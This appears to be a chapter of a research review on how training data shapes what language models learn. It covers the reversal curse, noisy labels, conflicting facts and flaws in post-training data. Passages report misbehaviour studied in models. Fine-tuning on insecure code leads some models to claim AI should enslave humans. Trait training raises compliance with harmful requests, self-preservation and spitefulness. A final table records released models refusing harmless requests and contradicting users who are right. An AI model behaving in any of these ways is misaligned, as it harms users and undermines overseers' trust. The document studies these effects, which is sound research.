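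But the score for random words was 0.13, so the sequence of parts of speech was not enough by itself, and the nonsense question about Paris is not a typical result. The vague wording also makes the drop harder to interpret. If a sentence says only that a writer is associated with something, the answer could be a birthplace, a language or a religion. In training, the sentence pattern was the best clue to which one was wanted, so using it was reasonable. Some of the errors may come from questions that had no single right answer once the pattern changed.

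Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in released models. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection that turns existing datasets into instructions with fixed templates. For each item, they labeled a template "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with it and "cross-domain" if it didn't, then replaced words in both kinds with synonyms. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini from 1.00 to 0.44. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

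These checks are much weaker evidence than the planted experiment. OLMo-2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on the tasks. The comparison also favours the in-domain templates, because the researchers chose them for having produced right answers. A small change of wording will often leave such an answer right, so any model sensitive to phrasing could show a drop, whatever the cause. The number of prompts may also have been small, since all of Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain scores on the tweets are multiples of one sixth.

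The team did not test models that write out their reasoning, but these models can also rely on false correlations. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) planted signals in the worked steps used to train a model. In one case, a value from the middle of the calculation always equalled the final answer, so the model could copy it instead of finishing the work. In another, the answer depended on whether its position in the text was odd or even. When the researchers broke these links, the model often still gave the answer that the signal indicated. A recursive model, which is given only the part of the calculation it is working on, had no access to the signals and was much more stable.

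## Experiments that leave something out of the training data

A model can go wrong because of what its training set lacks. To study this, researchers leave out one kind of example, train a model on the rest and test it on what they left out. They know exactly what is missing, which nobody does for a web corpus. A failure doesn't prove that the data were at fault, because a better learner might have filled the gap. For example, a learner could infer who a woman's husband is from a text that names her as his wife, but coding exercises alone don't provide enough information to determine how an assistant should give medical advice.

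### Facts stated in one direction

Language models that learn "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this with invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. These people could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

Each training document was a single sentence about one person. For 30 people the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. Every fact had 30 wordings in each order used. The team fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on these documents and then tested it with new wordings:

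| Order in training | Test in the same order | Test in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. The reverse scores were no better than guessing. Given a description, GPT-3 models of four sizes assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. A larger set of 40,000 documents didn't help a small GPT-3 model, and Meta's Llama-7B failed in the same way.

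When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt and asked for its reverse, all four sizes of GPT-3 scored between 97% and 100%. The models could handle the logic, so the failure concerns facts that a model has to recall from its parameters.

The training loss permits this failure. For a sentence in which A comes before B, it is

loss = −log p(A) − log p(B | A)

When the training text always puts A before B, no term in the training loss rewards the model for predicting A after reading B. A reader who knows how common each name is could work out the probability of A given B from the probability of B given A, but next-word training only adjusts the model's predictions of each word from the words before it.

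The same asymmetry appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. Web text probably mentions the celebrity first in most cases. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

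### Do models lack the rule or the right order?

A model might fail to reverse a fact because it has seen too few examples to learn that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this explanation from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on text about made-up people. For most people, the text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For the people in the test, it included only the "father" sentence.

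After training on sentences such as "A is the father of B", the models did far better on "Who is the son of A?" than on "Who is the father of B?" The first question requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in the same order as in training, while the second uses the relation from the training sentence but reverses the names. The models showed a similar gap for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders.

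A model could score highly on the question about the son without knowing the inverse relation, by recalling whoever usually follows A. A stricter test put a fact about unfamiliar people in the prompt. With 2,000 groups of people in the training text, models correctly answered over 95% of the questions about people they had read about, but almost none about unfamiliar people. Accuracy on unfamiliar people rose sharply above 2,000 groups when models completed sentences, and above 20,000 when they answered questions. Adding more wordings for the same 2,000 groups didn't produce this rise. Models therefore need enough different groups to learn the inverse relation, but learning it didn't remove the effect of word order.

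### A problem of names

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that a network fails to connect the name it reads with the name it has to predict. They first replaced names with a separate adjustable vector for each person and relation. Standard networks were trained on many facts in both directions and on others in only one, then had to supply the missing direction. These networks scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where always ranking the right answer first scores 1 and always ranking it second scores 0.5. When Wang and Sun replaced each person's vector with a two-part name, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though the training text still included facts about 50,000 people in both directions.

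They propose two causes. The early layers of a network build an internal representation of a name it reads, while the late layers build one for a name it is about to output. Nothing forces the two representations to match. Names that share parts also interfere with each other during training. Suppose that two names activate a layer in patterns α and β and produce the representations a and b. One training step of size η then changes a by

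change in a = −η × [ |α|² × (gradient for a) + (α·β) × (gradient for b) ]

If the patterns overlap, α·β is not zero, and learning about one person also alters what the network has stored about the other.

To test this, Wang and Sun built a network that predicts the internal representation of the answer instead of its words, using the same module that reads names. The network could reverse many facts. Its accuracy fell as more people shared each part of a name, and was near zero in deeper networks when 20 people shared each part. Storing each name separately restored much of the accuracy. Separate storage did not help a standard network, which suggests that the main obstacle is the mismatch between how a network reads names and how it predicts them. These designs required the researchers to know where each name was and that no two names referred to the same person, so they are more useful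 for testing the explanation than as a practical fix.

### What the model has to predict

A third explanation concerns the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gave an early version of it, reporting that GLM, which was trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared three training objectives. The first is standard next-word prediction. The second, masked language modelling, hides some words and has the network guess them from the words on both sides. The third adapts masking to ordinary left-to-right models, which read a copy of the sentence with gaps and then predict the complete sentence. Most facts in the training data appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared in only one. Models trained on next-word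 prediction scored close to 0% in every dataset when tested on the direction missing from training.

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right with gaps | Either method, never hiding the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows why the two methods work. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the network to predict A from B, which next-word training doesn't do. Without training in that direction, being able to look at words on both sides didn't help. The middle columns don't compare the methods fairly, because the team used different models for each method on the two language datasets.

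Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the successful networks had stored the two directions as one fact. The internal representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse, and no consistent offset led from one to the other. They conclude that the networks probably store two separate entries. But a network could link the two directions in other ways. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that networks able to reverse facts had a bilinear structure, in which a relation acts as a matrix connecting two people's representations, while networks that couldn't reverse facts lacked it. Even in the successful networks, an offset worked only for "husband" and "wife", so a search for offsets could miss a real link. Finding the bilinear structure only in successful networks doesn't by itself show that it causes their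 success.

These explanations are compatible. Next-word prediction does not directly train a model to predict A from B, and the mismatch between names it reads and names it predicts may stop it from learning to do so indirectly.

### Supplying the missing direction

The simplest fix is to add reversed text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each document twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. Accuracy depended heavily on what counted as a part. On a test with made-up symbols, reversing the order of all the words gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, presumably because the model had learned the long names backwards. Keeping each name intact gave 100% for both.

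The team also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on facts about invented celebrities. Reversing chunks of random length in the training text raised its accuracy at recalling a name from a description from 0% to 99%, and a description from a name from 4% to 70%. The benefit was much smaller for real facts learned in pretraining. When given a celebrity's parent, a model with 1.4 billion parameters named the celebrity 3.6% of the time after one form of reverse training, compared with 0.9% after ordinary training. In a set of invented biographies, models trained on reversed text could recover a person's full name from all six details given, but not from the birth date alone.

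A model can learn to answer reversed questions without training on reversed text. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that seem to convey nothing, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They proved that a simplified one-layer network trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob" gives every candidate for Bob's wife the same score. This matches the finding that GPT-3 didn't favour the right name over a random one. With the extra sentences, the right name gets the highest score. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband".

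In practice, the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters rose from about 0% to about 50% on 100 invented couples. It scored nearly 100% when each name was a single token and 10% when each name was three tokens, so tokenization matters here too. The extra sentences also taught the model to copy names from the question, because their answer is always a name that appears there. Early in training, it answered almost every question about Bob's wife with "Bob". When the team used the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts and copied the name about 60% of the time.

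Large corpora state common facts in both directions, which hides the difficulty models have recalling facts in reverse. Golovneva and colleagues point out that a fact mentioned only once appears in only one direction. The rare facts that set the theoretical limit on hallucination are therefore also the ones a model is least likely to recall in reverse.

### One wording or many

A model can also learn to repeat a fact without being able to use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In the *repeated* condition, the model trained on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the *varied* condition, it trained on 24 examples, including rewordings, questions with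 answers, a consequence of the fact in some situation, and a contrast with what people normally believe.

The test used new questions. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to apply it, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen (it would melt). The team graded every answer both strictly, requiring the right conclusion, and leniently, also accepting an answer that only stated the fact. A large difference between the two scores means that the model can state a fact it can't apply.

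The lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one after repeated training, and 3 to 4 points higher after varied training. Training longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact. The varied examples might have helped only because some of them contained worked conclusions, so the team also trained a model on 24 varied prompts that asked only for the fact or a paraphrase of it. The difference still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. Varying the wording seems to be enough to make a model's recall of a fact less dependent on the sentence used in training.

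Repetition did more damage when the model learned several facts in a row. After 20 facts, it answered 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly if all the training was repeated, and 46% if all of it was varied. To find out whether varied training had stored the early facts more firmly, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and changed the two stages separately:

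| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The figures show strict accuracy on the first fact, measured at the end. How the model had learned that fact made no clear difference, but repeated training on later facts made it much harder for the model to use. The fact had not disappeared, since even among facts that the model could no longer answer any question about, a median of 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability remained. One possible explanation is that training on a single sentence teaches the model to produce that kind of sentence whatever the question, which would be narrow overfitting that spreads to other facts. The experiment didn't test this directly.

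Gekhman and colleagues (2024), among others cited by O'Neill and colleagues, found that models learn new facts more slowly during fine-tuning than facts they already know. All the facts in the Zorvathine experiment were new, and most contradicted ordinary knowledge, so the benefit of varied wording may differ for facts that fit what a model has already learned.

More varied training data helps only if it includes the kind of example that was missing. Berglund and colleagues trained models on 30 wordings of a fact about each celebrity, all with the name and description in the same order, and the models still scored zero when tested in the reverse order.

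### Examples that show no limits

Fine-tuning sets usually cover one task and seldom show where the behaviour they teach should stop. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some, for example, claimed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

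According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On unrelated questions selected by the researchers, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original model 0%. Because of this selection, the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Nature Asia also reports that the effect occurred in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and that it is unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

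*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise with two control datasets. Models trained on secure code did not show it, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to produce it. Neither did models trained on insecure code framed as educational, so flawed code isn't enough either. The difference must lie in how the code relates to the request. Flawed code is what a teacher wants when asking for an example of a security flaw, but it harms someone who asked for ordinary help.

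The main training set fits at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and no example distinguishes them because every request is for code. The broad rule may also be easier to learn. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, a rule is easy to learn if it takes few bits to describe given what the model has already learned. A pretrained model was trained on a lot of text about malicious characters, so "harm the user" may take fewer bits than "harm the user in code and behave well everywhere else".

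### Good traits with bad side effects

Harmless training can also have unwanted effects elsewhere. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, in three language models. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned a model on 50 answers that displayed a single trait and then measured all the others. They removed test questions that overlapped with other traits, so that a change in one wouldn't automatically count as a change in another. The scores below are in standard deviations, on a scale that stretches differences near the extremes:

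| Trait trained | Trait that also rose | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Following moral duties | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

The first result could be another case of missing limits, since fifty examples of cooperation may never include a request that the model should refuse. The link between virtue ethics and spitefulness has no such obvious explanation. Some of these effects may be partly due to chance, because they are among the largest in a big table of results and the team ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. However, all of them appeared in all three models. Across all successful runs and methods, the other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as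 the trained one.

### Misapplied pattern or reasonable inference?

A model that turns hostile after learning to write insecure code has gone further than its training examples, but it is less clear that this is a mistake. If a new colleague sabotaged every program they wrote for you, you would be unwise to trust their advice on other matters. Hunter and colleagues describe a theory of this kind, the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model many kinds of character and later training provides evidence about which one the assistant is. On this view, the insecure code is evidence for a malicious assistant, and the educational framing removes that evidence.

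The educational control supports this interpretation but doesn't prove it. When a prompt requests flawed code, the model already assigns flawed code a higher probability, so its loss is lower and training changes it less. Researchers have offered the same explanation for *inoculation prompting*, a related technique that reduces emergent misalignment by adding an explicit request for the bad behaviour to each training prompt. Smaller changes to the model could explain both results without any inference about character.

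The trait experiments allow a more direct check of whether models infer a character from their training examples. If they do, the side effects of training should resemble the way traits go together in people. Hunter and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, list the known correlations between human traits, and used these as predictions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the changes measured after fine-tuning. The three models' results had an average correlation of 0.69 with each other, so human psychology accounts for perhaps half of what is predictable. Some predictions were in the wrong direction. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of the pattern in people.

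The training method also affected the side effects. When the team rewarded a model for showing a trait instead of giving it examples to imitate, the pattern of side effects had a correlation of only 0.42 with the pattern from fine-tuning. If the side effects came from an inference about character, they should depend mainly on the trait. Some changes also appeared whichever trait the team trained, and in one model they brought it closer to its state before post-training. This may reflect a loss of earlier training rather than an inference from the new examples. Such a loss can't explain the insecure-code result by itself, though, because training on secure code should then have had a similar effect.

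The evidence therefore suggests that the behaviour spreads partly through a sensible guess about the assistant's character and partly as a side effect of changing the parameters. Even the sensible guess is overfitting in the broad sense if the developer wanted the behaviour only in code, just as a newcomer who has only parked on weekdays may reasonably, but wrongly, pay on a Sunday.

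## Experiments that mix right and wrong answers

Wrong answers in a training set can mislead a model even when the set also contains right ones. To study such contradictory data, researchers take questions with known answers, replace some with wrong answers and train a model on the mixture. They can then test whether the model follows the rule behind the right answers, memorises the errors or does both. The outcome depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern.

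### Fitting random labels

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that image networks can perfectly fit a training set with randomly shuffled labels. That same year, Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on partly shuffled labels learn simple patterns first. Their accuracy on new images rises early in training, then falls as they fit the wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) recount both results in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. Rolnick and colleagues (2017) found that networks can still predict well after training with a large amount of random label noise.

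A network can learn to recognise digits even when every label in its training set is wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, gave each handwritten digit in a training set a label chosen at random from the nine wrong ones. The trained network labelled only 0.5% of new digits correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing. To score that low, it must have learned to recognise each digit and avoid the correct label, since no image of a three, for example, had the label "3" in training. When the researchers instead chose labels without regard to the image, accuracy was 10.1%.

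### A rule hidden behind memorised errors

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) studied modular addition, a task with an exact rule. The correct answer is the remainder after adding two numbers and dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested them on another 30%. They replaced up to 80% of the training answers with other numbers chosen at random, a far higher error rate than audits find in real datasets.

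The larger networks fitted the wrong answers as well as the right ones, and at 80% noise they did poorly on new pairs. But the training data still contained plenty of evidence for the rule. Addition gave the recorded answer for 20% of the pairs, whereas any particular wrong number had less than a 1% chance of being recorded for a given pair.

To look for the rule inside the networks, Liu and Lu used a known solution to the task. Each hidden neuron has one weight for every value of the first number a, one for every value of the second number b, and one for every possible answer c. In the known solution, each of these three lists of weights forms a wave:

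weight for a = λ cos(2πωa/113 + φₐ)

The weights for b and c have the same form, with shifts φ_b and φ_c. The frequency ω is the number of complete waves across the 113 values, and the shifts satisfy φₐ + φ_b = φ_c. If the neurons square their input, multiplying the first two waves produces a wave in a + b. This wave lines up with the third one when c is the right answer. Liu and Lu's main networks used a different function, ReLU, which has no known exact solution, but their weights also formed waves when the training data were clean. The researchers therefore tried a filter:

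1. For each neuron, they split the weights for c into waves of different frequencies and found the strongest.
2. They kept only that frequency in all three lists of weights.
3. They tested the filtered network on new pairs without training it further.

Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the filtered network's accuracy was nearly perfect. A second network, built from the discarded frequencies, reproduced many of the wrong labels but performed poorly on new pairs. Liu and Lu conclude that the original network had learned the rule, but the weights it used to memorise errors masked the rule in its output.

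The filter supplies part of the solution, since it turns any set of weights into waves, but it does not set the shifts. In the trained networks these approximately satisfied φₐ + φ_b = φ_c, a relationship the networks must have learned from the data. Using the filter also required knowing the form of the solution in advance. When the researchers instead kept whole neurons that seemed important, without using that knowledge, accuracy improved much less, because the rule was spread across many neurons that also stored errors. The result was also weaker in a transformer, where keeping the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

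Ketha and Ramaswamy report a similar effect in image networks trained on partly shuffled labels. They classified new images by comparing a layer's internal response with its typical responses to each class. In most of these networks, this method was more accurate than the network's own output for at least one layer. This is weaker evidence that training had taught the network a hidden rule, because the method also beat guessing on untrained networks with random weights. Some of its accuracy must therefore come from the images and the network's design.

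### Which comes first, the rule or the errors?

Liu and Lu also found that their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones at the start of training. This conflicts with the 2017 finding that networks learn simple patterns first. That finding is the reason for *early stopping*, which means ending training when accuracy on held-out data peaks, before the network has fitted many of the wrong labels. In the modular-addition experiments, the networks fitted the training answers long before they became accurate on new pairs, so stopping early would have left a network that had memorised errors and not yet found the rule.

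The effect probably arose because Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every update, whereas most developers use small random batches. The right and wrong labels pushed the parameters in partly opposite directions, but when there were few wrong labels, each update improved the fit to each wrong label more than to each right one. With small batches, an update that helps fit one batch's wrong labels seldom helps fit the next batch's, so Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear.

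They report the same order on handwritten digits, but those figures don't show that the network had memorised anything. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the right ones after one pass through the data. A network that ignored the corruption would have done the same. If it misclassifies 97.14% of the images, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine digits, about one in nine of its mistakes on mislabelled images will match the recorded label by chance, so it will match about 10.8% of the wrong labels. After the second pass, the network matched 6.47% of the wrong labels, compared with 6.0% expected by chance. Baygorrea and Gomes warn about such chance matches. The objection doesn't apply to modular addition, where the probability of a chance match is below 1%.

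Models trained on arithmetic sometimes learn the rule before they memorise the wrong answers, rather than after. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model gave the right answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers from its training data instead, and by the end it had memorised them while still answering new sums almost perfectly.

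The model continued to calculate the right answer even for the sums it had memorised incorrectly. When Du and colleagues tried to read the answer's first digit from the model's internal state at an intermediate layer, they recovered the right digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time. By the last layer, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the right one. For 3536 + 4028, which the training set gave as 6108 instead of 7564, memorisation had reduced one neuron's activity from 2.07 to 0.18 but barely changed its response to most other sums. When the researchers restored neurons to their earlier activity, the model lost many of its memorised errors but still answered new sums correctly. This helps explain why a few random errors do little harm. The model can store each one as a small exception and otherwise leave the calculation intact.

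### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Real errors often have a common source, such as a mistaken textbook or a widespread misconception. Krestnikov compared random errors with errors that follow one false rule. The training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version, every wrong solution contained a random error. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

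As the theory of conflicting answers showed, a model that only copies the frequencies in its training text can seem to prefer the truth. If the error in a problem can take four equally likely forms, such a model gives 0.5 to the right answer and 0.125 to each error, making the right answer four times as likely as any single error. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the possible errors in each problem, of which there were 12 on average.

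| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: how often the right answer beats the recorded error | Random errors: right answer's share of probability | One false rule: right answer's share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

In the last two columns, 50% means no preference. Only the largest model favoured the right answer over random errors, and by much less than the comparison with a single error suggests. The smaller models' low shares don't show a preference for errors, because these models also gave probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. No model favoured the right answer when the errors followed one false rule. Their shares in that case are slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter,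 and short texts tend to get higher probabilities.

Krestnikov had earlier compared only two answers at a time and concluded that models favour whichever set of answers takes fewer bits to describe. When the errors came from two false rules instead of one, the right answer's success rate in these comparisons rose from 47% to 79%. But its share of the total probability stayed at 48%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

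The type of error also affected the answers that models wrote. At 86 million parameters, a model trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, while one trained with consistent errors solved 35.5%. Some of this gap arises because random errors spread probability across different wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most likely single answer even if it is no more likely than all the wrong ones combined.

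A later experiment used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and added errors that were harder to predict than a single false rule, but still learnable. Each wrong product differed from the right one by an amount from a fixed list of ten, chosen by the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. The right answer's share was 54 to 57% with random errors, 49 to 51% with one false rule, and 43 to 45% with the learnable list. Even so, in the model with 474 million parameters, the right answer had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the list gave. Training on learnable errors may therefore have made the models less sure of the right answer without making them favour the wrong one.

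Consistent errors did not all have the same effect. When the false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, the right answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. On Wikipedia paragraphs, however, models again failed to filter out consistent errors. When half of the training paragraphs had names replaced according to one fixed scheme, such as "Japan" for every "France", models favoured the original version in only 46 to 49% of comparisons.

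### Frequency, style and source

In the experiments described so far, right and wrong answers were mostly equally common. When 60% of the solutions followed a single false rule, Krestnikov's models favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they favoured it in 90%. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every right solution, the right answer received 36% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the training text.

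Style can also affect which of two equally common versions of a fact a model favors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies in different styles. The sets disagreed about each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on both sets, the team measured which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. If style made no difference, the model would favor each set's version about 50% of the time.

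| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

The model favoured newspapers over novels about as often when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it wasn't just matching the style of the test. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. The preference for a source also varied widely between types of fact. In the newspaper–novel comparison, the model favoured the birth date given by the newspaper 80% of the time, but the employer given by the newspaper only 55% of the time.

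Li and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining which kinds of text tend to agree with other texts. To test whether a model can learn this, they attributed the conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, additional biographies with no named source mostly supported the first group. The model tended to favour that group's version for other people too, even though nothing else in the data supported either side. When the additional biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference. The same method could remove or reverse the preference for newspapers over novels. This shows that fine-tuning can create such a preference, but they did not test this in pretraining.

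These experiments are an example of the dependence on tone that theory predicts. Judging a source by its record is sensible if the record reflects accuracy, but the model in this experiment had only agreement between sources to learn from. If many newspapers copy the same error, they will agree with one another and look reliable. A related problem arises when the conflict is in the prompt instead of the training data. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models favour sources that appear more credible, but repeating a claim can reverse that preference.

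### Where two versions of a fact meet

To find where a conflict arises inside a model, *Where Knowledge Collides* compared two copies of each of four language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people, and the other on only one biography per person. They estimated each copy's next-word prediction at every layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, predictions became less certain in the copy trained on conflicting biographies but kept becoming more certain in the other. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared in the last few layers.

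The researchers then tried to make the models switch from one version to the other. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which are components that move information between words. When the team amplified 30 heads that supported the other version, the models switched in 84 to 99% of cases. For real facts, the same method worked in only 48 to 78% of cases. The models had probably met the real facts many times in pretraining, which would make it harder to isolate the heads that support just one version.

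The team found no small set of attention heads that resolved conflicts in general. The heads that mattered for at least half of the invented people changed the answer in at most 52% of cases, and in at most 29% for real facts. This suggests that the model retrieves the two versions through different components and outputs whichever gets more support. The search examined only attention heads, and a more thorough one might still find a shared mechanism.

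### From arithmetic to large language models

Arithmetic differs from most factual knowledge because one rule connects all the examples. A model that has seen many correct sums has good evidence that 3536 + 4028 is not 6108. For an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, it can use only how often each version appears and clues such as the style or source of the text. The hidden rule in Liu and Lu's networks is therefore a better guide to how models learn mathematics and programming than to how they learn isolated facts.

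The strength of an effect in small models also does not reliably predict its strength in large ones. Krestnikov's three smallest models showed no preference for the right answer over random errors, but larger ones did. Above 400 million parameters, the preference did not grow steadily with size, but these models processed less than half of their training text, so longer training might change the result. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

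The arithmetic models also started from random weights, while a developer who fine-tunes a large model starts with one that has already seen many correct sums and common misconceptions. That pretraining could help the model reject an unfamiliar false rule, or make it quicker to adopt a familiar one. The order of the three kinds of error is more likely to carry over than the percentages, because it was the same at every model size from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

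## Tests of released language models, traced back to their data

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answered "no" to the question "Is 5+8=13?" and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The model evidently had the right sum, so poor arithmetic can't explain the "no". In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found many such failures in released models and attributed them to the way developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks. Each chunk is meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing harmful requests or correcting mistaken users. If the prompts in a chunk also share some incidental feature, the model may learn to show the behaviour whenever a prompt has that feature.

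Haiku rejected most correct sums of two small numbers, except where the numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. In 20 trials of each wording, it always answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Isn't 2+5=7?". Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error.

Unlike experiments with planted flaws, these tests examine models that people use. But a test alone shows only that a model responds to some feature of the prompt. Finding out why usually requires the training data, which most companies keep secret.

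### A search for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, that only needs to send prompts to a model and read the replies. A researcher first writes a rubric that describes a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. The tool also needs a long list of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions like "The query is in Russian". It then repeats four steps:

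1. It draws up to five attributes at random and has a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
2. It sends the prompts to the model under test, and another language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 against the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all the rounds so far.
4. It gives each attribute a weight, which is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that used it. In the next round, attributes with larger weights come up more often.

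For example, an attribute that appears in two kept prompts, with scores of 80 and 90, has a weight of 170. The next round draws it twice as often as an attribute that appears in one kept prompt with a score of 85. Separate searches tend to settle on different attributes, so the team typically ran 15 at once.

They searched seven models for five kinds of failure. The table shows what percentage of the 75 final outputs from each search broke the rubric:

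| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Needless mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Contradicting a user who is right | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
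| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

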